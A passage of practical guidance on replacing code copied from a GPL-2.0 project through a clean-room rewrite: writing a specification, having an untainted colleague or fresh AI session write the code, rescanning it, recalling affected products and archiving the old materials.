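The programmer who knows the function should describe what it must do: the format of the bank's file, the results the product needs, and examples of payments with the correct invoices. The description should leave out the old code's names, constants, error messages, order of steps and scoring formula. The formula may be an unprotected method, but choosing a different rule for ties avoids a dispute over whether it is.

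A colleague who has seen neither the function nor the GPL-2.0 project then writes the replacement. If the colleague uses an AI assistant, they should start a new session and keep the old function out of every file the assistant can read, because including original code in the prompt makes copying more likely.

The employer should scan the new version the same way as the old one and expect some matches, because the 15 lines for the database, the bank's format and routine checks will probably look much the same. If the new function has 45 lines and only those 15 match, a third of it still resembles the project. That is acceptable if the project's other 21 lines, which contained the original author's choices, have no counterpart in the new code.

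The employer also needs to search its other products for the copied code, because programmers and agents reuse code that works. If it has already sold a product containing the code, it should notify its vendor and insurer, stop distributing the old version and send customers an update. The update won't cancel claims for copies already sold.

The old function, the prompt and the scan results should go into a restricted archive, separate from the code that programmers and their assistants work with.
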